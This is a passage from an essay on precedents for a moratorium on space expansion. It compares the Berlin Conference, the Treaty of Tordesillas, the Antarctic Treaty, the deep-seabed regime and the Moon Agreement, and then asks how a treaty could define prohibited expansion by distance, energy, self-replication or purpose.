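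The new conditions were easy to meet or avoid. A country had to give notice only after it had taken the land. Neither article covered existing possessions or the interior, which was most of the continent, and neither limited how much land one country could take.

Article 35 didn't cover protectorates either. In theory, the ruler of a protectorate kept his country but let another power control its foreign relations. In *Between law and history* (2015), the legal scholar Matthew Craven describes a British draft treaty that offered local rulers the Queen's "gracious favour and protection" if they promised not to deal with other governments. Other powers wanted Britain to govern the protectorates it claimed, but the British delegates won an exemption. Just before the conference, a senior Foreign Office official was still asking how Britain should interpret its own treaties.

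No Africans took part in the conference. The organisers did not even invite Zanzibar, which all the important European states recognised as fully sovereign. John Kasson, an American delegate, argued that a power should get the voluntary consent of the people whose land it took. The United States refused to ratify the agreement, which Wang attributes to the other powers' rejection of African chiefs' rights. A week before the signing, the *Lagos Observer* wrote that the world had perhaps never seen "a robbery on so large a scale" (*A robbery on so large a scale*, African Arguments, 2024).

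King Leopold II of Belgium gained the most. His private association claimed to hold treaties with more than 450 chiefs, and it persuaded one government after another to recognise it during the conference. It became the Congo Free State, which ruled most of the Congo basin. The powers had promised free trade and no monopolies in the basin, and had planned an international commission to oversee the river. They never set up the commission, Leopold's state ran monopolies, and the Congo suffered some of the worst brutality in colonial history.

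Craven thinks the free-trade plan helped cause this result. Traders needed someone to keep order, so an agreement intended to keep the Congo open to everyone led to colonial rule. A company might gain control of the asteroid belt in a similar way if governments asked it to keep the belt open because they trusted it more than one another.

### Did effective occupation speed up the scramble?

By 1914, European states had extended their control to almost 90% of Africa, and only Ethiopia and Liberia had kept their full independence. Historians disagree about how much the Berlin rules contributed to this expansion.

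Some think the rules made the powers claim land faster. If a country must govern land to own it, one that waits may find a rival's officials already there. Wang says there is "little doubt" that the new law of occupation prepared the way for the fierce competition of the next two decades, and that the scramble peaked in the first five years. European agents collected large numbers of treaties from chiefs, often by questionable means, to support their governments' claims. Governments hastily drew boundaries along lines of latitude and longitude, with little regard for who lived there. This view rests on the incentive the rule created and on how much land the powers took soon afterwards.

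Others think the conference made little difference. The historian Sibyl Crowe (1942), in *The Berlin West African Conference, 1884–1885*, argued that its legal importance had been exaggerated and that all its regulations failed. She noted that the rules on occupation covered only coasts, nearly all of which European powers had already seized, and amounted to little more than a promise to tell the other powers afterwards. Thomas Pakenham, a later historian whom Craven quotes, wrote that "The Scramble had precipitated Berlin", not the other way round. The British politician Lord Salisbury recalled that nobody at the Foreign Office thought about Africa when he left in 1880, but that European nations were almost quarrelling over it when he returned in 1885.

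Crowe and Pakenham seem to be right about Article 35. It didn't apply to the interior, yet the powers took the interior just as eagerly as the coast. Wang writes that they met its requirements inland anyway, but also that they claimed territory far beyond the areas they controlled. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* likewise says that they often claimed land in the interior without showing effective occupation. They relied partly on the "hinterland" doctrine, which gave whoever held a stretch of coast a prior claim to the land behind it. The rise from 10% to almost 90% can't settle the dispute because it covers 14 years before the conference as well as 29 years after it.

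But the conference may have sped up the scramble before it had agreed on any rules. Craven argues that the prospect of negotiations encouraged governments to extend their claims to bargain from a stronger position. Germany declared protectorates over Togoland and Cameroon in July 1884, while Bismarck was discussing a conference with the French. The British finished a round of treaty-making on the Niger only days before the delegates met, and then presented themselves as "the Niger power". A British explorer was still collecting treaties in what is now northern Nigeria during the conference. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, but governments that expect to negotiate over territory have a reason to grab some first. Announcing that talks on dividing space would begin in two years could have the same effect, unless governments also agreed that nothing built after the announcement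 would count toward a claim.

The conference did help the European powers divide Africa without fighting one another, though they used a great deal of force against Africans. Wang credits the duty to give notice with discouraging any one power from taking everything, because rivals who heard about a seizure could protest or take something comparable. So a rule can calm relations between claimants while they take everything more quickly. That would be a poor result for supporters of a moratorium, who want to keep the universe unclaimed as well as prevent a war over it.

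### Effective occupation with self-copying machines

A strict version of Article 35 in space would require claimants to physically expand into whatever they claimed. That might sound fairer than letting someone claim a galaxy just by declaring it theirs, and it fits Locke's view that people should own only what they have worked on. But self-copying machines would make that expansion very fast. Suppose each country owned whatever asteroids its machines controlled, and its machines doubled in number every month. A country that started six months before its only rival would have 64 times as many machines and would end up with more than 98% of the asteroids.

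Accepting weaker evidence of occupation would cause a different sort of race, in which countries scatter small probes and claim everything nearby, much as European powers used a fort or a treaty to claim a whole region. This would probably do less harm, because governments can cancel a paper claim more easily than they can remove a planet's worth of factories. In Africa, though, armies followed the paper claims. A hinterland doctrine for space would be especially dangerous, since a single probe at the edge of a galaxy might give its owner a prior right to billions of stars.

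The exemption for protectorates also has a modern equivalent in the safety zones of the Artemis Accords. If a moratorium restricted claims but not safety zones, countries could use the zones to get most of what they wanted from a claim.

### Tordesillas and the countries that hadn't signed

Spain and Portugal tried to avoid such a race by dividing the land before they had found it. *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494* drew a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Everything east of it that Portugal had found or would find belonged to Portugal forever, and Spain got the same right in the west. Neither could send ships across the line to explore, trade or conquer. If a Spanish expedition found new land on the Portuguese side anyway, Spain had to surrender it immediately, so it gained nothing by arriving first.

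The two crowns had good reasons to accept the treaty. World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* notes that Spain had the potential riches of the Americas while Portugal had the stronger navy. They also asked the Pope to punish anyone who broke the agreement. But they left out the rest of Europe and the people living in the lands they were dividing. Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* recounts that Francis I of France demanded to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him. Other European courts eventually rejected the Pope's authority over undiscovered lands, and French, English and Dutch settlers took land that the treaty had given to others.

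The line didn't hold between Spain and Portugal either. Portuguese settlers moved far beyond it in Brazil, and in 1750 the two crowns agreed to replace it there with a border based largely on the land each already occupied. A division of the galaxies that relied on the United States and China to respect each other's shares could fail in the same way. A third country that later learned to build probes would not be bound by the agreement unless it had received a share and joined, and the United States and China might stop enforcing a boundary that their settlers had crossed long ago.

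### How the Antarctic Treaty froze the claims

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica by the 1950s: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. Governing a place helps to establish a claim to it, so these countries set up bases and post offices in the region, although it had no permanent inhabitants. In 1952, Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay.

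*The Antarctic Treaty* dealt with these disputes without deciding any of them. Under Article IV, no member gives up an existing claim, and no member has to recognise anyone else's. Nothing done while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Australia can therefore still treat about two-fifths of the continent as its own, while the United States recognises none of the claims. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Antarctic Treaty* (2013) reports that none of the seven claimant countries has renounced its claim and that the United States and Russia maintain a right to make claims of their own.

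This arrangement removes the main reason to hurry. A country that builds ten stations this year gets no better claim than one that builds none, so a country loses nothing by staying away. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Antarctic territorial claims* describes the treaty as putting aside the potential for conflict over sovereignty. This was easier than resolving the conflict because the rivals only had to agree that their positions would stay the same.

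The treaty also makes cheating hard. Members must announce expeditions and stations in advance, whereas the Berlin rules let a country seize land first and report it later. Members with voting rights can appoint observers, who may visit any station at any time and inspect the continent from the air.

Members of the Antarctic Treaty have no general right to leave. A member can withdraw only after a dispute over an amendment, and withdrawal under the procedure for review conferences takes at least four years, compared with one year for the Outer Space Treaty.

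| | Berlin, 1885 | Tordesillas, 1494 | Antarctica, 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a country gained by arriving first | Coastal land, if it gave notice and established authority | Land on its own side of the line only | No claim, but possibly a vote |
| Notice to rivals | After taking the land | None | Before sending an expedition |
| Inspection | None | None | Anywhere, at any time |
| Who was missing | Africans | Local people and the rest of Europe | Most countries at first, but any UN member may join |

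The weak point of the Antarctic system is how it grants votes. A country that joins later can vote only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station. The James Martin Center counted 48 member states, only 28 of which controlled the decisions. Occupation therefore brings influence, though not ownership. In space, such a rule would give countries a reason to build outposts during the moratorium to gain a say in what happens after it.

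Some countries have also continued to act as if occupation might matter one day. In late 1977, Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay so that her child would be born there as an Argentine citizen. She gave birth in January 1978. The birth can't support Argentina's claim while the treaty lasts, but Argentina may have seen it as an easy precaution in case the treaty ends.

An expansion moratorium would have the same problem on a much larger scale. If countries expected shares to be assigned afterwards according to who had built the most, they would build whatever the moratorium allowed. The parties would need to promise that activity during the moratorium would not increase anyone's share. They would find this promise easier to believe if they had already agreed on a formula for the shares, or at least on which facts the formula could use.

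### The mining ban and 2048

The 1959 treaty didn't mention mining. In 1988 the members adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, but Australia and France refused to support it in 1989, and it never came into force. In 1991 the members signed an environmental protocol in Madrid that bans all mineral resource activity except scientific research.

People often say that this ban runs out in 2048, but it has no expiry date. Until then, the members can change it only if all those with voting rights agree. The protocol came into force in January 1998, and after 50 years any voting member can call a conference to review it. Lifting the ban will still be difficult:

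- A majority of the members must approve the change, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had votes in 1991.
- Three-quarters of the current voting members must then ratify it, including all 26 of those countries.
- Binding rules on mining must be in force before the ban can end.

Any of the 26 can therefore keep the ban in place by refusing to ratify the change. If the conference approved an end to the ban but the change hadn't taken effect within three years, a country that wanted to mine could withdraw. Its withdrawal would take another two years, so it could not leave this way before about 2053.

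The important feature is that the ban continues if the members disagree. Without such a rule, a country that wanted to expand could block agreement until the moratorium ran out. But the same rule would let one country stop everyone from expanding, perhaps forever. The drafters in Madrid could accept that risk because people could live well without Antarctic minerals.

### How far does Antarctica resemble space?

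Claims were easy to freeze in Antarctica because nobody could make much money there quickly. Thick ice covers nearly all of the rock, and valuable whales could be caught at sea, where the treaty preserved high-seas freedoms. In Africa, traders and investors were already pressing governments for access when the delegates met in Berlin. An agreement like Article IV probably would not have survived in the Congo in 1884, even if someone had proposed it.

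The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on claims still seems to have mattered. Countries competed to show authority in Antarctica before the treaty and had much less reason to do so after it. This is better evidence than a comparison with Africa, because the continent's ice and minerals were the same before and after. But there was never a rush of settlers to stop, so we can't learn from Antarctica whether a freeze would survive once a country expected to gain most of the Sun's energy by breaking it. Governments might agree to a freeze now, while they expect to gain little from breaking it, but they would need to make it hard to leave before their expectations changed.

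Antarctic stations are also easy to find and remove. They need regular supplies from outside, and if a government tried to turn one into a colony, other countries could object for years while it was still small. A mine in space that depended on parts from Earth would be similar. Once machines could make all their own parts, they could build more machines while countries argued, so there would be more to remove each month. Nobody could stop a probe to another galaxy once it was too far away to catch, so a treaty could not rely on inspectors finding violations afterwards.

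## The deep seabed and the Moon: resources declared a common heritage

The Antarctic Treaty left open who owns the continent, but governments tried to settle ownership of the deep seabed and the Moon before anyone could mine them. They declared both the "common heritage of mankind", which means nobody may own the resources and countries will share the benefits under an international regime. The seabed regime now has more than 170 members and a headquarters in Jamaica, but governments never created one for the Moon.

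### From Pardo's speech to an international regulator

Potato-shaped lumps called polymetallic nodules lie on the ocean floor some five kilometres down. They contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, and by the 1960s they were attracting commercial interest. On 1 November 1967, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed making the seabed beyond national limits a common heritage managed by a new international body. He feared that the few countries with the right technology would otherwise divide up the ocean floor and put weapons on it. Pardo acknowledged in his speech, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), that Malta's initiative had caused "some astonishment, if not suspicion". Odunton (2012), who then led the resulting organisation, said that no other statement had done more for the rule of law in the oceans.

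Pardo thought mining was close. He estimated that an agency created in 1970 could be earning about $6 billion a year by 1975.

In 1969 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution much like a moratorium on expansion. It said that states and companies must not exploit the deep seabed until an international regime existed, and that nobody would recognise any claim to it before then. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, and both the United States and the Soviet Union voted against. The resolution wasn't binding, so it mainly expressed the wishes of countries that couldn't have mined the seabed anyway. A year later the Assembly declared the deep seabed a common heritage with no votes against. This declaration was much easier to support because it left open what sharing would involve.

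A conference that lasted from 1973 to 1982 worked out the details and produced the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). The seabed rules are in Part XI, which the International Seabed Authority (2022) describes as the hardest part to negotiate and the main reason for the convention's rejection. Part XI bars states from claiming any of the deep seabed and requires mining there to benefit mankind as a whole. It also created the Authority, which issues contracts to explore and mine. All parties to the convention belong to the Authority's Assembly, which elects a 36-member Council to supervise the contracts. The Authority is also meant to have its own mining company, the Enterprise.

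### One site for the miner and one for everyone else

A regulator that wants to reserve part of a resource usually knows less about it than the company applying to mine it. Part XI deals with this by making companies propose sites in pairs. Under the procedure described in the International Seabed Authority's *Current status of reserved areas with ISA* (2024), a developed country applying to explore for nodules must propose an area large enough for two mining operations, up to a total of 150,000 square kilometres. The applicant divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and supplies survey data to support the estimates. The Authority reserves one part for the Enterprise or developing countries and gives the applicant a contract for the other.

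This resembles letting one child cut a cake and another choose a piece. Suppose an applicant knows that one part is worth $8 billion and the other $2 billion, but claims they are equal. If the Authority believes this and chooses at random, the applicant will get $5 billion on average, the same as if it had divided the site equally. The applicant would gain from lying only if it could predict the choice.

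The rule also makes applicants pay for surveying the reserve. A similar rule could work well for asteroids, where a company would have to find two good ones to get one. Nobody could survey a distant galaxy this way, but the applicant would also know little more about it than anyone else.

However, reserving a site for poorer countries doesn't mean they will get most of the profit. The Enterprise has never mined anything, and developing countries may sponsor private companies to explore the reserved areas. Nauru and Tonga sponsored two such companies, which now belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The sponsors can expect payments if mining starts, but shareholders elsewhere would presumably get much of the profit. The same could happen to a reserve of galaxies if countries without probes leased their shares to countries with probes.

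### What the industrial countries got in 1994

President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, mainly because of Part XI, and other industrial countries had similar objections. Several passed their own laws to license seabed mining. By the early 1990s the convention was clearly going to come into force without most of the countries able to mine the seabed or pay for the Authority. Governments therefore negotiated a second agreement and adopted it in July 1994. It kept the common heritage principle and the paired sites but removed much of what the industrial countries disliked.

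| | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners could have to sell theirs to the Enterprise | No compulsory sales |
| Output | Limits to protect mines on land | No such limits |
| The Enterprise | Members had to finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it must start with joint ventures |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of a mining contract | No fixed fee until commercial production begins |
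| Later changes | Three-quarters of members could impose changes on the rest | Members lost this power |
| Council votes | No veto for a small group of large consumers | Three of the four members representing large consumers can block a decision |

Most industrial countries joined within a few years. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, and President Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate together with the convention, noting that the agreement made "legally binding changes" to the seabed rules. But the Senate never voted on either. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to block the two-thirds majority the treaty needed.

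According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), when the Authority's members elected part of its Council in July, they agreed that Italy would give up its seat if the United States joined the Authority.

The industrial countries therefore got better terms by refusing the first version, and the most powerful of them got those terms without accepting any obligations. A country expecting to lead in space could likewise demand concessions on a moratorium and then refuse to join.

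The United States also lost little by staying out, because it already had most of what it wanted from the rest of the convention. The convention gives coastal states rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore and protects the passage of ships. Reagan claimed a 200-mile zone in 1983 and said that the United States would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea. Those benefits helped attract countries that cared little about nodules, but the United States could enjoy them without joining.

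### Nauru and the two-year deadline

The 1994 agreement also included a way to stop members from delaying the mining regulations forever. If a company is ready to apply for a mining contract, its sponsoring state can ask the Council to finish them within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider the application and "provisionally approve" it under whatever rules exist.

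Nauru invoked this two-year rule in June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 without any regulations. The Council declared that nobody should mine commercially until it had finished them. Lawyers disagreed about whether it could reject an application in the meantime, but NORI hadn't applied, so the Council didn't have to settle the question.

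The regulations were still unfinished at the Council's July 2026 meeting. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, delegates made progress on identifying who really controls a mining company, but still disagreed about how to price environmental damage and how to compensate countries that mine the same metals on land. By then, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or precautionary pause.

A similar rule could prevent a space moratorium from continuing just because nobody could agree on what should follow it. But it would give up the safeguard that the Antarctic mining ban has, because that ban stays in force if the members disagree.

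### The United States goes around the Authority

In March 2025, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply for permission from the United States instead. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the US government license American companies to mine beyond national waters. In that act, Congress said the United States was not claiming sovereignty over the seabed, and it included a similar statement about celestial bodies in its 2015 act on space resources.

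The United States argues that seabed mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas, like fishing, and that a country can't lose this freedom through a treaty it never joined. Van Dyke and Yuen (1982), in *"Common Heritage" v. "Freedom of the High Seas"*, criticised the logic of this position and discussed the practical difficulties of mining without a treaty's protection. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, said in 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

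In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licences and permits for mining beyond national waters. The White House's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) gives the supply of critical minerals and China's growing influence as reasons. It also requires a report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible. So the administration had not ruled out sharing, but it wanted to consider the terms outside the system that other countries had negotiated.

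In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, began allowing companies to apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit at the same time. But as of July 2026, NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* listed no recovery permits and only two licences, both issued in 1984 and held by Lockheed Martin.

The Metals Company has two applications in progress, both for parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich region of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico:

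- The first is for exploration only. NOAA certified in May 2026 that the company was eligible for a licence, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Permit Applications and Consultation Requests* (2026), but it must complete an environmental impact statement before issuing one. Conservation groups sued in September, alleging that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).
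- The second also asks for permission to mine commercially. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) announced in August that the application contained the required information. In November the company said that it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) points out that this decision is only about certification, so an environmental review would still have to follow.

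Other companies have applied too. Delegates at the Authority's July 2026 meetings complained that applications made outside the convention overlapped with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas, roughly the size of Austria. American companies could therefore get part of what the pairing rule had set aside for poorer countries.

The Authority has struggled to respond. In January 2026, Carvalho asked 21 contractors whether anything might put them in breach of their obligations, and all said no. In May, NORI and its Tongan sister company asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of an international tribunal, to suspend the inquiry. In July, the Chamber told the Authority to explain its procedures to the two companies and told both sides not to make the dispute worse. Greenpeace told delegates that NORI's data, collected under a contract with the Authority, had helped its parent company's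 American subsidiary apply to the United States. The Council still extended NORI's exploration contract, but several members insisted that this did not prejudge the inquiry. Members could not agree to ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention.

UNCLOS members have some power over a company that relies on their people and businesses. Article 139 requires each member to ensure that its nationals follow the seabed rules. The University of Southampton's Jon Copley said it would be "effectively illegal" for the university to help with such mining, given Britain's treaty obligations (The Straits Times' *Scientists, firms deny support for South Pacific deep-sea mining project*). A miner also needs ships, insurance, ports and somewhere to process the metal, and many of the firms that provide them are in member countries. A space company would be vulnerable in the same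 way if it had to buy parts abroad, but not if its factories could copy themselves.

Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. In November 2026, the US government leased more than 31 million acres of the seabed in its own waters off American Samoa, which the Authority doesn't regulate. The winning bidder offered $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre (Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026)). That same month, a stock promotion quoted by PJ Media valued the metals in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone at $16 trillion. The two figures are for different places, and we can't tell much about the profit from mining metal from its value on the seabed. Nearly 60 years after Pardo's speech, people still don't know whether seabed mining will make much money.

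### The Moon Agreement's unfinished promise

The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement in December 1979, while the seabed negotiations were still going on. It applies to the Moon and other bodies in the solar system except Earth, so it would not restrict settlement around other stars.

Article 11 of the Moon Agreement makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. It bars countries, companies and individuals from owning the Moon's surface, subsurface or resources "in place", whereas the Outer Space Treaty refers only to national appropriation. The agreement's members also promise to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of these resources when it "is about to become feasible". The regime must provide for orderly development and share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that have contributed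 to exploring the Moon.

This is an early example of the if-then rules that MacAskill recommends, but the agreement doesn't define "feasible" or say who decides when exploitation is about to become feasible. A robot might be able to dig up lunar ice decades before anyone could do it at a profit. A conference to review the agreement requires a request from a third of the members, currently six countries, and the consent of a majority, currently nine. The General Assembly had a chance to revisit the agreement in 1994, ten years after it came into force, and took no action.

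It is also unclear what members may do before the regime exists. Some critics think Article 11 effectively forbids mining until then, which would let any country block mining by refusing to agree on a regime. The American delegation said during the negotiations that the agreement imposed no moratorium, and the text contains no such ban. The phrase "in place" also suggests that someone could own a rock after digging it up. A moratorium on expansion would have to be explicit, like the one the General Assembly adopted for the seabed in 1969.

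The Moon Agreement had 18 parties at its peak and has had 17 since Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024, a year after giving notice. Saudi Arabia had joined the Artemis Accords six months before giving notice, and many observers connect the two decisions. But countries can join the Accords without leaving the Moon Agreement, since Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands belong to both. None of the 17 remaining parties has landed a spacecraft on the Moon by itself. India has, but it signed the agreement and never ratified it.

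### Why did so few countries join?

Supporters of commercial space usually blame the common heritage clause for keeping major space powers out of the Moon Agreement. The L5 Society, an American group that wanted to build space colonies, campaigned against the agreement in 1979 and 1980, arguing that nobody would invest in mining if an unknown international body might later take the profits. The United States never signed. The concern about investment fits American politics well, but the Soviet Union, which had no private investors to protect, also resisted the common heritage idea during negotiations and stayed out of the agreement.

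A second explanation is that the agreement was too vague, though vagueness can't be the whole problem. A government that joined would be promising to set up a regime without knowing what it would charge, who would control it or how it would divide the benefits. But Part XI settled many such questions, and its terms drove away the United States and other industrial countries.

The explanation I find missing from both accounts is that joining brought almost no immediate benefit.

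Developing countries stood to gain most from sharing lunar resources, yet most of them didn't join the Moon Agreement either. Neither fear of losing profits nor American lobbying explains this very well. Many of these countries did join the Law of the Sea Convention, probably because it also gave them control over fishing and oil off their own coasts. A space moratorium might therefore attract more members if it also offered immediate benefits, such as better rules on orbital debris or access to satellite services.

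### Bargaining before the stakes are clear

Pardo proposed the common heritage before anyone had a working mine to lose, which made it possible for governments to agree on it in 1970. They didn't know how much the nodules were worth, but they had a good idea of who would be able to collect them. The negotiations therefore divided the countries that expected to mine from those that expected to share the proceeds. Similarly, if governments already think the United States or China will lead in space, uncertainty about the value of other galaxies won't make them bargain as equals.

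Starting early also matters because negotiations are slow. The Law of the Sea Convention came into force 21 years after the conference that negotiated it began. If governments waited until self-copying factories were about to become feasible and then took 21 years to bring a treaty into force, an industry that doubled every year would have grown about two-million-fold by then.

An early agreement can still fail if a capable country stays outside it. The United States pursued seabed mining without waiting for proof that nodules were profitable, because it saw China as a rival and hoped for a secure supply. One such country can do only limited damage on the seabed, because a mine takes years to build and covers a small part of the ocean floor. In the solar system, a country outside a moratorium could outgrow all the moratorium's members combined.

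The number of countries that join a moratorium therefore matters less than whether it includes the few that could soon expand into space. It might be best to start with an agreement among those few, before any of them is confident of winning, and promise every other country a share. Without that promise, the agreement would repeat the mistake of the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands between themselves and left everyone else out.

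## Where permitted industry would end and prohibited expansion begin

The few countries that could soon expand into space would first have to agree on what counts as expansion. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio transmissions, approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a network of up to a million data-centre satellites. They would orbit within about 1,000 km of the ground, so few people would call this settling the universe. But SpaceX's application, quoted in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), describes the network as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses all the energy of its star.

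A moratorium would have to permit that step or forbid it. Negotiators could base the limit on distance, energy captured, mass processed, the capacity to self-replicate, a mission's purpose, or whether an activity creates a legal claim, but each of these criteria fails in some cases.

### Distance

The simplest rule would forbid anyone to leave the solar system. The clause MacAskill suggests in his essay for Forethought is slightly looser, since it would allow this with international agreement or for verified scientific purposes. It also covers claims, so it would stop a government from granting titles to stars that nobody had visited. MacAskill thinks small changes to a law's wording could matter a great deal later. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, seems to treat everything except the Moon as an afterthought in its phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies".

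The solar system has no agreed edge. The Voyager probes left the bubble of particles that the Sun blows outwards at about 120 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, but the Oort cloud probably extends hundreds of times farther. A probe moving at half the speed of light would pass the Voyagers' boundary after 33 hours, so inspectors who waited for it to cross a border would be too late. Measuring speed would work better. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, anything coasting outwards at more than about 42 km per second will eventually escape.

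Such a rule would stop every interstellar settler, but it would also have stopped the Voyagers, which would need more than 70,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. It would not stop a country from taking all the Sun's light without sending anything outwards.

Moving the line closer to Earth creates a different problem, because a ban on leaving Earth orbit would apply to dead satellites as well as to mines and factories. The Russian article *Орбита не резиновая* (2026) reports that SpaceX asked for permission to retire some Starmind satellites into orbits around the Sun, and that the FCC put off the decision until it had more evidence.

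### Energy and mass

An energy limit would directly address the race for the Sun. Each Starmind satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million of them would generate up to 250 billion watts, a little over 1% of the power humanity uses. That is about one part in 1.5 million billion of the Sun's output, so after SpaceX's "first step", generation would have to double about 50 more times to match the Sun.

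Suppose a treaty limited each country, including its companies, to a billionth of the Sun's output. That is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so for a long time the limit would restrict hardly anyone. But a country that reached it and then broke the treaty could take the Sun's whole output by doubling its energy capture 30 times, which would take two and a half years at one doubling a month. Making the limit a thousand times stricter would add only ten months' warning.

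A cap would still help because, unlike a ban on distant launches, it would let followers catch up. A rival one year behind that kept growing as fast as the leader had would catch up a year after the leader reached the cap.

But the cap would not stop probes from leaving. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-ton probes at half the speed of light would take about 10²¹ joules. A country at the cap could collect that much energy in 43 minutes, while Starmind would need more than 120 years.

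Inspectors would have to measure the area of everyone's collectors and their distance from the Sun, since a collector ten times closer receives a hundred times as much light. They would also have to work out who really owned each collector.

A limit on mass would be a less direct way to prevent the same thing. It would stop a country from taking Mercury apart, and inspectors could sometimes check compliance by putting a small spacecraft in orbit around an asteroid and measuring how the asteroid's gravity weakened as miners removed material. But the mass someone processes is a poor measure of the power they gain. Collectors a hundredth as thick capture the same sunlight with a hundredth of the material. And if a replicator could weigh 30 grams, a limit high enough to permit any mining would permit billions of replicators.

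### Machines that copy themselves

In a memo announcing that SpaceX would buy his AI company xAI, Elon Musk proposed building satellites on the Moon and firing them into deep space with an electromagnetic launcher. He wrote that this could add 500 to 1,000 trillion watts of AI satellites a year and harness a "non-trivial percentage of the sun's power" (quoted in Universe Today). Each year's additions would equal 25 to 50 times humanity's present energy use, but even at the higher rate, reaching 1% of the Sun's output would take nearly four billion years. Reaching it sooner would require the factories to multiply too, and Musk expects "self-growing bases on the moon".

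A limit on self-replication looks attractive because it would allow ordinary mines and satellites but stop the machines that could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. But self-replication comes in degrees. Borgue and Hein's proposed spacecraft, for example, would make only 70% of its own mass.

| Share of each new factory made on site | Factory built per ton shipped from Earth |
|---|---|
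| 70% | 3.3 tons |
| 99% | 100 tons |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tons |
| 100% | No limit |

If a site in space could make 99.9% of its equipment by mass, a million tons of imported parts a year would be enough to build a billion tons of factories. Other countries could still stop its growth by stopping the shipments, but they would lose that power if the site could make everything it needs. It would therefore be sensible to set the limit just before that point, perhaps by requiring all advanced chips to come from Earth.

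To enforce this, inspectors would need a complete list of the parts a site used and would have to check which ones it could make. They would also have to watch for sudden changes, since one delivery containing a small chip plant might enable the site to make all its parts. The rule would apply to people as well as robots. A town on Mars that could survive without supplies from Earth could presumably build a second town, so a strict ban on self-replication would also ban the independent settlements that might save humanity after a disaster on Earth.

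The rule would miss an industry that multiplied on Earth and launched its products into space. If factories on Earth were doubling every month, no machine in space would need to copy itself. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) says the company's Starship rockets could eventually carry millions of tons a year into orbit.

### Purpose

MacAskill's exemption for science would let researchers send a camera past another star. But inspectors can't measure the camera's purpose, and its owner can change that purpose after launch. Governments have abused such exemptions before. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that a Japanese whaling programme, which had killed about 3,600 minke whales in the Antarctic, was not for scientific research, despite Japan's claim. The judges asked whether the programme's design, including the number of whales,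 made sense for its stated aims, rather than trying to determine Japan's motives.

Inspectors could check whether a probe is able to slow down. A probe that only flies past a star doesn't need to, and one that can't slow down can't settle anywhere. A braking rocket big enough to stop a fast probe would also be hard to hide. A clause that permitted only probes without brakes would therefore be much easier to verify than one that permitted only probes with scientific aims. The clause would need some refinement, because a slow probe might brake by using a large, lightweight sail to catch a star's light. It would also prevent scientists from putting a probe in orbit around another star. Neither problem seems serious for a temporary ban.

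A rule based on purpose would be far too strict inside the solar system, because it would forbid every commercial satellite unless lawyers could show that selling computing power isn't acquisition.

### Legal effect

Negotiators could instead let people build what they liked but agree, as governments did in Antarctica, that nothing built would support a claim. Inspectors would only have to read licences and registers. This rule would remove one reason to hurry, but it would also let someone fill the solar system with factories.

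The dispute over Starmind shows that some companies would lose little if claims were prohibited. Blue Origin, a rival, asked the FCC to state in SpaceX's licence that the licence conveyed no rights to particular orbital shells, the bands of altitude in which satellites fly. SpaceX called this a truism, complained that no other company's licence would include it, and insisted that it had never claimed exclusive access. It also calculated that its satellites would occupy 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km up.

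That figure assumes that each ring of satellites fills a tube one kilometre wide. The same arithmetic would leave room for 20,000 networks of a million satellites each, but SpaceX claims only that "multiple" similar systems would fit. A company that owns no part of a place can therefore still make it much harder for others to use.

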